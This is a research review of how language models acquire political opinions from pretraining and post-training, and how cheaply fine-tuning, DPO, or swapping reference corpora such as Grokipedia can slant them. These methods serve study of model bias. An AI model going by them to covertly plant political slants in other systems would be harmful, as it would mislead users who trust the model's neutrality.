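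A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. A base model with the same pattern of stances at a tenth of the strength would get the same score. Because the four pretraining sets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their result doesn't establish causation.

### Changing the corpus

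An experiment that alters the pretraining text gives better evidence. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining versions of Llama 2 13B, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web documents. They then gave every version the same kind of English-language post-training.

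The researchers asked the models about Chinese politics in Chinese and compared the answers with those of a version that had no extra pretraining. If the extra text made no difference, each version would give the more pro-government answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model did so almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable to the government, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 web documents answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

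This is direct evidence that pretraining text can change opinions and that the change can survive post-training. But the conditions favoured a large effect. Llama 2's earlier training data contained little Chinese text, the new text came at the end of pretraining, and the English post-training probably contained little about Chinese politics to counteract it.

Waight and colleagues found long overlaps with state-scripted or state-curated news in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, so state media could have more influence on models' opinions in languages with less text online.

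The finished chatbots also behave as this explanation would predict. When Waight and colleagues put the same questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. (Chinese text that the state never touched could also be more favourable to China than English text is, so this comparison can't isolate state media.)

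### Swapping the post-training data

Another approach is to finetune the same base models on different data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One example is the framing effect, where a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% death rate. They finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds per combination to measure the effect of chance.

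The researchers scored every resulting model on 32 biases and asked whether the scores grouped better by base model or by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For a single model it is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which other people had already trained on shared instruction data, gave the same ranking.

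So the base model mattered more, although 0.104 still means a lot of overlap. The base models also differ in more than their corpus, because OLMo and T5 have different architectures. None of the 32 biases is a policy opinion, and a model could get its framing effects from pretraining and its views on immigration from somewhere else.

Before any instruction training, the OLMo and T5 base models scored 0.04 and −0.03 on a test of belief bias, in which prior beliefs interfere with judging an argument's logic. After their original instruction training, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' instruction datasets, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive. Something about each base model therefore largely determined the direction of the later bias, even though testing the base models alone would have shown almost none.

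### Evidence for post-training

If the corpus fully determined a model's opinions, we would expect base models to show some trace of them. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) looked for one using statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test. They put 89 statements to 11 models in 30 ways, three times each, and used a trained classifier to sort the 88,110 responses, most of which were free text.

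Their measure starts with the statements from one side of politics. If a model agrees A times, disagrees D times and gives N neutral answers, its bias towards side d is

$$\mathrm{Bias}_{d}=\frac{A-D}{A+D+N}$$

The overall score combines the two sides:

$$\mathrm{Bias}=\frac{\mathrm{Bias}_{\mathrm{right}}-\mathrm{Bias}_{\mathrm{left}}}{2}$$

The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, for a net agreement of 0.5. It agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, for a net agreement of −0.3. Its overall score is (−0.3 − 0.5)/2, or −0.4. A model that agrees with 90% of the statements on each side and disagrees with the rest scores 0, because a general habit of agreeing cancels out.

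The base models all scored around zero, and the instruct versions scored to the left in all three open families tested (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral). These are old models, but MillStone reports that David Rozado found the same pattern in 2024.

However, a model can score zero either by arguing carefully for both sides or by answering at random. Faulborn and colleagues found signs of random answering in base models, whose lean to the left or right depended heavily on the words before the statement. The Llama 2 7B base model leaned moderately left when asked for its "opinion" and strongly right when asked to "please respond". The instruct versions were steadier and stayed on the left across different openings.

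In the CES survey comparison from the previous section, Aldahoul and colleagues also tested base and instruct versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They ran each model five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first, then used its most common answer to each question to place the model on the same scale as the human respondents. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06, and the three instruct models were all close to −2.75.

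| Model | Leftward shift, 2022 questions | Leftward shift, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Most of the base models scored close to voters who identify with neither party. The exception was Llama, whose base model scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. More than half of Llama's final lean on that survey was present before post-training.

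Post-training also made the answers more one-sided. The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as mixed as the median voter's or more so. The instruct versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training either introduces the partisan lean or substantially amplifies it, but the comparison doesn't settle which.

### Which country is in the right?

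Models from different countries often favour different political figures and governments, but studying finished chatbots is a poor way to find out why. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies all at once. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that the state also influences how people and media outlets communicate, which changes the text available for training.

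Comparing a company's base model with its own chat model removes some of these problems. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven companies in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They gave the models scenarios about a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, since a model with a real preference should then reverse its answer. Their main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios where the answers usually reversed.

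They report the preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing China divided by the probability of choosing the other country. Zero means no preference. The Qwen 2.5 base model scored −0.15 and the chat version scored +2.91. In ordinary odds these are

$$e^{-0.15}\approx 0.86 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{2.91}\approx 18.4$$

So the model went from slightly worse than even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1, or from a probability of 46% to 95%. The odds grew by a factor of about 21. (The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is where the odds ended up.)

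Qwen is by far the most dramatic case. Converting the scores for all four Chinese companies gives a more mixed picture:

| Model | Company | Odds of choosing China, base | Odds after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 0.86 | 18.4 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it, and Yi moved away. All three Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) moved against China. So six of the seven models moved in the direction one would guess from the developer's location. Seven coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, 12.5% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

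Qwen's preference doesn't seem to depend only on facts about China. With invented countries, the chat model was most favourable to Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favourable to Bretherland, which sounds English. Mistral's preferences were the opposite. But Qwen's preference was much weaker when it reasoned before answering. When Bladon and Bent let it do so, its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country, and the odds at the point of answering were about 2.3 to 1 (log-odds of +0.84), compared with 18 to 1 when it answered without reasoning.

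The paper's title also overstates its evidence. Post-training consists largely of data too, and the study didn't examine who wrote that data or why. Bladon and Bent say they can't tell a deliberate pro-China policy from a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness.

### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

They conflict only if a neutral score from a base model means that pretraining left the model with no lean. That is doubtful, because it is very hard to get meaningful answers from base models. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the option listed first. In Bladon and Bent's study, the Mistral 7B base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%.

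Noise of this kind can hide a model's lean. Suppose a base model responds to the content of a question 10% of the time and otherwise picks an answer at random. If its underlying lean on Faulborn's scale is −0.6, it will score about −0.06, which looks neutral. If post-training raises the 10% to 90% and changes nothing else, the model will score −0.54. The measured shift would be large, even though the whole lean came from the corpus. This example is invented, but it would produce the pattern that Faulborn and colleagues found.

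Random answering can't fully explain base models' responses. For the three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept, the most common answer to more than 85% of questions stayed the same when the options were swapped. These answers didn't line up with either party. Their stability could still come from something other than opinion, such as a tendency to favor proposals that sound positive.

Few-shot prompting gets more usable answers out of base models. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, showed models how a Swiss politician had answered 60 policy questions and had them predict that politician's answer to another one. They repeated this for 192 politicians and calculated

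$$\mathrm{Bias}=\hat{p}_{\mathrm{yes}}-\bar{A}$$

where the first term is the average probability the model gave to "yes" and the second is the share of politicians who really said yes. A positive score means that the model overestimates agreement.

For most questions, instruction training made relatively little difference. In Llama 3.1 70B, the bias went from 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on a free-market statement and from 3.4 to 4.9 on redistribution. But on whether it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time, the bias went from +21.0 to −26.5. The base model overestimated support for this traditional view and the instruct model underestimated it, which is a big leftward change.

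This suggests that base models can have measurable leanings and that post-training can reverse them. But the models are asked what somebody else would say, so their answers are only indirect evidence of their default opinions. The method can also fail, as it did with the OLMo base model, which answered "no" to every question.

The two explanations are also less distinct than their labels suggest, because post-training has its own corpus. The SFT data for Olmo 3 contain 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a much stronger skew than in any of the pretraining sets. The SFT data contain fewer political documents overall, but they come later in training and show an assistant answering a user. A model could plausibly learn its default opinions from them even if it had learned none from the web.

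That skew could have arisen without anyone intending it. One cluster of topics in the SFT sample has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", and its examples seem to be the kind that teach a model to be polite and avoid offence. Under the labelling instructions, support for social justice counted as left-leaning, so these examples may account for part of the ratio. Post-training could also shift opinions without any political content, for instance if it favours a writing style that is more common on one side of politics.

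The studies also cover different subjects. Ceron, Faulborn, Aldahoul and their colleagues mostly asked about domestic policy, Bladon and Bent about disputes between countries, and Itzhak and colleagues about errors of judgement. A company or government may care how a model describes its country but not whether the model shows a framing effect, so the same stage of training may not dominate in all three subjects.

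### The most likely explanation

The evidence best fits a mixed account, in which pretraining gives the model a range of positions and teaches it which ones tend to go together, and post-training then strongly influences which ones the model expresses by default. This would explain why instruct models are so much more consistent across issues than base models. A modest number of political examples in post-training probably made one kind of answer more likely, and the models had already learned from the corpus what else people who answer that way tend to think. Those examples are unlikely to have taught the models a position on each of 46 survey questions.

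The mixed account also allows for different post-training data to have different effects on the same base model. Bhatia and colleagues found such differences when they trained a small Llama model separately on WildChat and Alpaca. If post-training only revealed a fixed lean already in the base model, the choice of data should have mattered much less.

Qwen's preference for China is harder to explain. Alibaba may have trained it directly, or post-training may have brought out something the model had learned from Chinese text. The scripted-news experiment makes the second explanation plausible. However, the other three Chinese companies presumably also used a lot of Chinese text, and their models have nothing like Qwen's preference. That points to Alibaba's post-training, but only weakly, because the companies' pretraining data also differ.

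### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Bladon and Bent suggest testing models such as OLMo, whose developers release checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each stage of training. Comparing these checkpoints would show when a lean becomes visible but not where it came from, since a lean that appears after SFT could have been hidden in the base model.

A better experiment would vary both stages independently. Itzhak and colleagues describe part of it: pretrain the same model on different corpora and then give each version identical instruction data. They rejected it as too expensive. The full version would use two corpora, one with a left-heavy mix of political documents and one with a balanced mix, but otherwise as similar as possible. Each base model would then go through politically neutral post-training and, separately, left-leaning post-training. Two of the four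 combinations would be especially informative:

| Explanation | Left-heavy corpus, neutral post-training | Balanced corpus, left-leaning post-training |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus supplies the lean and post-training reveals it | Left | Centre |
| Post-training supplies the lean | Centre | Left |
| Both contribute | Somewhat left | Somewhat left |

The base models would also need testing, with reversed statements and with few-shot examples balanced between the two sides, to give a fair chance of detecting any lean that exists before post-training. The hardest part may be agreeing on what counts as neutral post-training, because training a model to be polite could also give it a political lean. One option is to post-train on several candidate datasets and check whether the result depends on the choice.

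With three random seeds for each kind of post-training, the experiment would produce twelve finished models from two pretraining runs. Those two runs would account for most of the cost. Researchers could avoid them by giving an existing base model extra pretraining on left-heavy or balanced text, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese news. But this would test only text that a model sees at the end of pretraining, which may influence it more than the same text mixed in from the start.

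## How far can deliberate training move a model's opinions?

Researchers have been training political slants into language models since at least early 2023. That year David Rozado fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on right-leaning answers and called it RightWingGPT. The computing cost less than $300, and the model scored as right-leaning on political questionnaires that placed ChatGPT on the left. In 2024, PoliTune, by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, used DPO and LoRA to train left and right slants into two small open models.

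These early projects showed that researchers with an ordinary budget could change which side a model took on a questionnaire. But questionnaire scores have all the weaknesses described earlier, and researchers can't tell from a single slanted model which part of its training mattered. More recent experiments measure the shift topic by topic and vary the data and the training method separately.

### Supervised fine-tuning sets the stance early

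The most detailed of these experiments is *Value Drifts*, the study from which this report takes its definition of a default opinion. Bhatia and colleagues took their 550 test questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts about values written by people in 75 countries. They saved checkpoints throughout training and put the questions to each one. Their first measure, drift magnitude, is the change in the share of a stance s between two checkpoints t and t′:

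$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

If 20% of a model's answers on immigration are neutral before training and 58% are neutral afterwards, the drift magnitude for "neutral" is 0.38, or 38 percentage points. The second measure, drift time, is the fraction of the training run that passes before a stance gets close to its highest or lowest share:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{steps until the share is near its extreme}}{\text{total steps}}$$

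"Near" here means within the 95% confidence interval of the extreme value. A low drift time means that most of the change came early.

SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, had large effects. In the smallest Llama model, the neutral share on abortion rose by 73 points, while support fell by 30 and opposition by 43. The drift time for neutral answers was 0.09 on all 11 topics. This is the lowest value in the SFT results, so it presumably marks the first checkpoint, which the researchers saved after 500 steps of 128 conversations each. If so, the model had settled into its new stance after at most 64,000 conversations, and possibly far fewer.

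Neither WildChat nor Alpaca, the two SFT datasets in the study, was designed to teach opinions, but the models trained on them leaned the same way as the data. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples related to their test questions and found that 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples supported the topic. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and the models trained on them learned to do the same.

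### Why ordinary preference data changes less

Bhatia and colleagues then put the SFT models through preference optimisation on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs of answers from each. They compared PPO, DPO and a newer method called SimPO (simple preference optimisation). SimPO has no reference model. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

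where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. The preferred answer has to beat the rejected one by a margin γ, and once it does, there is little reason for the model to change further.

The paper describes the resulting drift as minimal to none. That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points under any method with UltraFeedback. It is less fair for climate change, where SimPO raised support by 27 points and cut neutral answers by 24. That cut is about as large as the 25-point rise in neutral answers that WildChat had caused in the smallest Llama model. Ordinary preference data can evidently undo some of the neutrality a model learns from SFT, though it rarely moves the model from one side to the other.

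The likely reason for the small shifts is that the two answers in a pair usually take the same position. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference between them the value gap. They estimated the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic, and then took the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\left(p_w(s) - p_l(s)\right)^2}$$

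The distance is 0 if the two answers take the same stance and about 1.41 if one clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. It was very small for most pairs in both datasets. The answers differed mainly in features such as length, tone and writing style, so a model trained on these pairs learned mostly about those features.

### Widening the gap between the answers

To test this explanation, the researchers made a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had another model, Qwen2.5 72B, write two answers to each, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They then trained some models with the supportive answer marked as preferred and others with the labels reversed. Both groups saw exactly the same text, so any difference between them must come from the labels or from chance.

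DPO had a large effect. Before DPO, the small Llama model trained on WildChat was neutral on abortion in at least 85% of its answers. Training it with one set of labels raised support by 84 points, and training it with the other raised opposition by 90. On immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points and opposition by 46, compared with 0 and 8 for PPO and 15 and 2 for SimPO.

The table below gives the average shift towards the trained stance across all 11 topics, calculated from the paper's results for each topic.

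| Starting model | Trained towards | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen3 4B after WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| Qwen3 4B after WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Small model after Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Small model after Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

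(The last two rows don't name a model because the paper prints identical shifts for Llama 3B and Qwen 4B after Alpaca. One of those tables must be a copying error.)

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already tends towards but moves it only part of the way towards one it doesn't. The Qwen results after WildChat fit this, since DPO moved that model almost twice as far towards support as towards opposition. The Llama results don't fit, because DPO moved that model slightly further towards opposition on average, and on abortion it must have made opposition the dominant stance.

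Their conclusion that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT also needs a qualification. They attribute this to the penalty for straying from the reference model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger shifts. But PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model 36 points towards opposition, further than DPO did, and the paper's settings list only one standard penalty for PPO. A possible explanation is that PPO can reinforce only the answers a model produces. A model trained on WildChat is neutral so often that PPO rarely has an opposing answer to reward, whereas a model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often.

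The methods are also hard to compare because they used different learning rates. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step, and the researchers set it 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, following recommendations from earlier papers. The table therefore compares the three methods at standard settings, and it can't show that DPO would still move opinions furthest if all three used the same learning rate.

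The paper reports that these shifts did not degrade the models' general skills on standard tests, but its own figures show a small loss. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the Qwen 4B base model scored 73.0%. Its score fell to 69.8% after SFT on Alpaca and then to 67.5% after DPO towards support. More than half of the loss came from SFT on ordinary data, before DPO introduced a deliberate slant.

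### Training on two encyclopedias

The preference data above are openly partisan. A developer might instead change the mix of reference material, which few people would recognise as an attempt to change a model's politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested this with Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, written by its Grok model. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Grokipedia's political content and sources are to the right of Wikipedia's.

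The researchers found 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They trained one copy of Qwen3 8B on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, and did the same with Qwen3 32B. They used LoRA to train each copy on its articles once, which came to roughly 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger.

They then had each model debate simulated users over five turns on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. The simulated users had different politics but could defend the same position. For example, two users might both reject the claim that a company's only responsibility is to its shareholders, one arguing that this view leads companies to exploit workers and the other that it weakens national industry. Judge models recorded whether the tested model challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the user's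 argument, and the researchers counted accepting or amplifying it as adoption.

The researchers measured the gap between left-wing and right-wing users in the probability that the model adopts their argument, adjusting for the position the user was defending, how knowledgeable the user seemed and several other factors. A positive number means the model was more likely to adopt left-wing users' arguments.

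| Further training | Qwen3 8B gap (points) | Qwen3 32B gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

The paper's abstract says that training can largely erase or reverse the lean. "Erase" is the safer word, because neither Grokipedia figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the smaller model's unadjusted adoption rates were higher for right-wing users.

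The Wikipedia copies serve as a control, since they went through the same kind of training on the same subjects. Their gaps also shrank, by 3.1 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger. So about 14.4 points of the smaller model's 17.5-point change came from using Grokipedia's text instead of Wikipedia's. For the larger model, it was 8.5 out of 14.2. Both models ended up with almost no gap, so these figures don't show that the larger model is harder to move. It is unknown whether more training would have moved either model further to the right.

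This experiment measures how a model responds to other people's arguments, which is related to its own opinions but not the same. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models without extra training were much more willing to adopt an argument for a progressive position than one for a conservative position, whoever was making it. The comparison of the two encyclopedias covers only the gap between users, and that gap could disappear while the model still favoured progressive policies as much as before.

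The gap could also close simply because the model accepted everybody's arguments, or nobody's. There is slight evidence that this may have happened to the larger model. Its 95% confidence interval after training on Grokipedia runs from −0.9 to 1.2, less than half as wide as before training, and adoption rates close to 0% or 100% would narrow the interval in this way. This is only a guess, and the smaller model's tilt towards right-wing users is harder to explain this way.

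### Matching one person's views

It is harder to give a model the particular combination of views that a real person holds than to move it to the left or right. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) attempted this by training a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 US voters. Each model trained on most of the person's or party's survey answers and was tested on other questions. The prompt gave only a country, so the model had to learn the person's or party's politics from the answers.

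Training had two stages. The first was SFT on arguments for the stances in question, which another model had written in the Swiss and US cases. The second was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO. For each question, the model being trained writes eight attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. An attempt earns one point if its answer matches the real one and up to one more for following the required format, and it loses 0.01 for every token by which its reasoning misses a target length. The total is its reward r. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

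$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

GRPO makes attempts with a positive advantage A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer in the same format and at the same length, the model learns nothing from the group. This is probably one reason GRPO usually worked better after SFT.

For example, one question was whether unequal chances in life are "not really that big a problem". Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered no, on the grounds that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training on a right-wing US voter's answers, it answered yes and gave the reason that some inequality is needed to encourage hard work and innovation.

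The next table shows how often the largest model in the study, Magistral 24B, gave the right answer to questions it hadn't trained on. In the few-shot condition, the prompt contained some of the person's other answers.

| Method | Swiss candidates (two options) | German parties (three options) | US voters (three options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 71.4% | 44.6% | 42.5% |
| SFT | 70.8% | 72.6% | 52.8% |
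| SFT, then GRPO | 73.9% | 75.1% | 62.3% |

Training clearly beat few-shot prompting for German parties and US voters but was barely better for Swiss candidates. The German result is less impressive given that always choosing each party's most common answer on the test would have been right 62% of the time, about 13 points below the full training. These models learned much of each profile but were still wrong about a quarter of the time or more.

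### Why right-wing and centrist profiles were harder

The models matched left-wing profiles best. Berdoz and colleagues compared the groups using the F1 score, which for a given answer option is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the model's uses of that option that were correct, and R is the share of the person's uses of it that the model matched. Averaging over the options stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the most common one. Swiss candidates on the left had clearly higher scores than those in the centre or on the right. The pattern was similar but weaker for German parties and US voters.

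Neutral answers explain some of the difference among US voters. The models were worst at predicting when somebody would be neutral, and the right-wing voters in the sample were neutral most often. Removing the neutral answers raised every group's score, but the right still trailed the left. The Swiss questionnaire had no neutral option, so the gap there needs another explanation.

Left-wing candidates may be easier to match because the models already lean left and so have less to learn from a left-wing profile. Berdoz and colleagues tested this by reversing every answer a Swiss candidate had given, so that each yes became a no, and training Llama 3.1 8B again. The reversal turns a right-wing candidate into a roughly left-wing one and vice versa. If the model's lean were the whole explanation, the reversed right-wing candidates should have become about as easy to match as the original left-wing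 ones.

The right-wing candidates became easier to learn but didn't catch up. The left-wing candidates, once reversed, fell to roughly the level where the right-wing ones had started. Berdoz and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that left-wing profiles may be intrinsically easier to learn, perhaps in addition to any effect of the model's lean.

This result is decent evidence that the model's lean matters, but weak evidence for anything beyond that. Its two halves don't fit together well. Reversing a candidate's answers preserves their pattern, so if left-wing candidates were easier to match because their answers followed a simpler pattern, they should have stayed ahead of where the right had started. They didn't, which suggests that the direction of the answers was the main cause. But if direction were the only cause, the reversed right-wing candidates should have caught up with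 the original left, and they didn't. With six candidates in each group and 12 test questions per candidate, chance could account for the mismatch. Reversal also creates profiles that no real politician holds, and it turns a candidate who usually says yes into one who usually says no.

Berdoz and colleagues placed the Swiss candidates and their trained models on a two-dimensional political map to check whether the models were simply falling back on a left-wing default, which would be expected to move them left. Models of right-wing candidates ended up to the left of the people they represented, but models of left-wing and centrist candidates ended up further right and more conservative. Overall, the models drifted towards the centre and the conservative side. The paper's main text also describes an overall shift to the right, but the map's caption says there was no clear left–right bias.

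Much of the drift towards the centre is what random mistakes would produce. Suppose a candidate's answer to a question is a, coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the model gets a share e of its answers wrong at random. Its average answer is then

$$(1-2e)\,a$$

With 30% of answers wrong, this comes to 0.4a, so the model looks much more moderate than the candidate even though it has no preference for moderation. The effect is smaller on the map, because the model supplied only the 12 test answers and the other 48 were the candidate's own. The conservative drift could have a similar cause if the sampled candidates were more liberal than average, since moving towards the middle would then mean becoming more conservative.

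The political slant of the arguments used for SFT also affected the results. Berdoz and colleagues generated one progressive and one conservative set of arguments, each covering both sides of every policy. Progressive arguments made the models of right-wing candidates considerably worse without consistently improving those of left-wing candidates. Conservative arguments did the opposite, though they harmed the models of left-wing candidates less. A right-wing candidate may support a policy for conservative reasons, and a model trained only on progressive reasons for it is apparently worse at predicting what else the candidate supports.

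### Training compared with a persona

Telling a model whom to imitate takes much less work than training it. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas* (2025), Bernardelle and colleagues had models take the Political Compass Test while playing each of a large collection of invented characters. Most of the characters landed in the left-libertarian quarter. The researchers then added explicit political labels to the character descriptions. Right-authoritarian labels moved every model substantially towards that corner, while left-libertarian labels produced smaller shifts.

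Prompts can also produce large shifts, and moving right wasn't the difficult direction, probably because the characters started out on the left and had more room to move that way. However, to play a label such as "right-authoritarian", the model only has to know the stereotype of what people with that label usually say. Berdoz and colleagues wanted to reproduce the views of specific voters and parties, and in two of their three countries even a prompt containing real answers did far worse than training.

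A persona also leaves the model's default opinion as it was, whereas training can shift it, for as long as the change lasts.

### What determines the size of the shift

How much data is needed depends heavily on how directly it expresses the desired stance. The preference dataset in *Value Drifts* averaged about 860 pairs per topic, which was enough for DPO to take a model from almost always neutral on abortion to almost always taking one side. Chen and colleagues (2024) also got large shifts from small slanted datasets. The encyclopedia experiment used tens of thousands of articles, possibly more than it needed, to remove a gap of about 16 points, but those articles never showed the model how to answer a political question.

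More data keep helping for longer when the target is a detailed profile. Berdoz and colleagues trained the German party models on 10% to 100% of the available questions, with 10% being only about 65 to 76 questions per party. Accuracy generally rose with more questions, and it rose most for the far-right AfD, whose positions the researchers think were furthest from the model's own. The pro-business FDP didn't follow this pattern, possibly because its positions changed during the period the data cover.

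Model size made little difference in the range these studies covered. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models on WildChat, the neutral share rose by an average of 41 points across the 11 topics in both the 3B and 8B Llama models. It rose by 34 points in the 4B Qwen model and 30 in the 8B. Together with the encyclopedia results, these figures give no strong reason to think that size protects a model from a slant. But the largest model that Bhatia, Elbouanani, Berdoz and their colleagues trained had 32 billion weights. The leading commercial models are probably much larger and have gone through far more post-training, so the results may not apply to them.

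There is also no general rule that models are harder to push to the right. Six of the topics in *Value Drifts* have a fairly clear left–right reading: abortion, climate action, economic policy, gender and LGBTQ+ rights, immigration and the death penalty. These are the average shifts on those six, again calculated from the paper's figures:

| Starting model and method | Shift when trained left (points) | Shift when trained right (points) |
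|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat, DPO | 64 | 58 |
| Qwen3 4B after WildChat, DPO | 56 | 26 |
| Small model after Alpaca, DPO | 29 | 32 |
| Small model after Alpaca, PPO | 10 | 35 |

Only the Qwen model was clearly harder to move right than left after training on WildChat. The Alpaca-trained model moved further right than left under PPO, probably because most of its answers already leaned left, leaving little room to move further that way. Training can therefore produce right-wing answers on a chosen issue even when a model leans left by default. Reproducing all the views of a particular right-wing voter or politician is harder, and so far models have done it less accurately than for people on the left.

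## Does the trained opinion hold, or does the old one return?

Researchers measured most of the shifts in the previous section soon after training ended. The earlier opinion could return if a developer later trains the model on something else or a user argues with it. The most developed argument for expecting it to return concerns further training, and begins with the fact that post-training uses much less text than pretraining.

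### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-trained models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to their pretraining behaviour. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back close to where it started with far less data than post-training used.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A compression program that knows which tokens are likely can give those tokens short codes. The expected code length for a text x is

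$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k -\log_2 p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})\right]$$

which is the quantity that pretraining minimises, apart from the units. A model has a limited number of weights, so it can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to fit one huge dataset and one small one, a slight improvement on the huge one saves more space overall than a large improvement on the small one.

Ji and colleagues then asked what happens when a little new data joins the pretraining data D₁ and the post-training data D₂. They derived

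$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where γ is a measure of how poorly the model compresses each dataset, l is the amount of new data relative to D₂, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If pretraining used a thousand times as much text as post-training, the fit to the post-training data should deteriorate roughly a thousand times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in a row, where the weaker spring stretches more.

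The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets at once, so the order makes no difference. In practice, recent data can have a large influence. For example, the 6,400 Chinese news articles that shifted Llama 2's answers were a tiny share of its training text but came at the end. The proof also assumes a particular distribution of responses in the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main theoretical limitation. k is therefore an unreliable way to predict how quickly an opinion will disappear.

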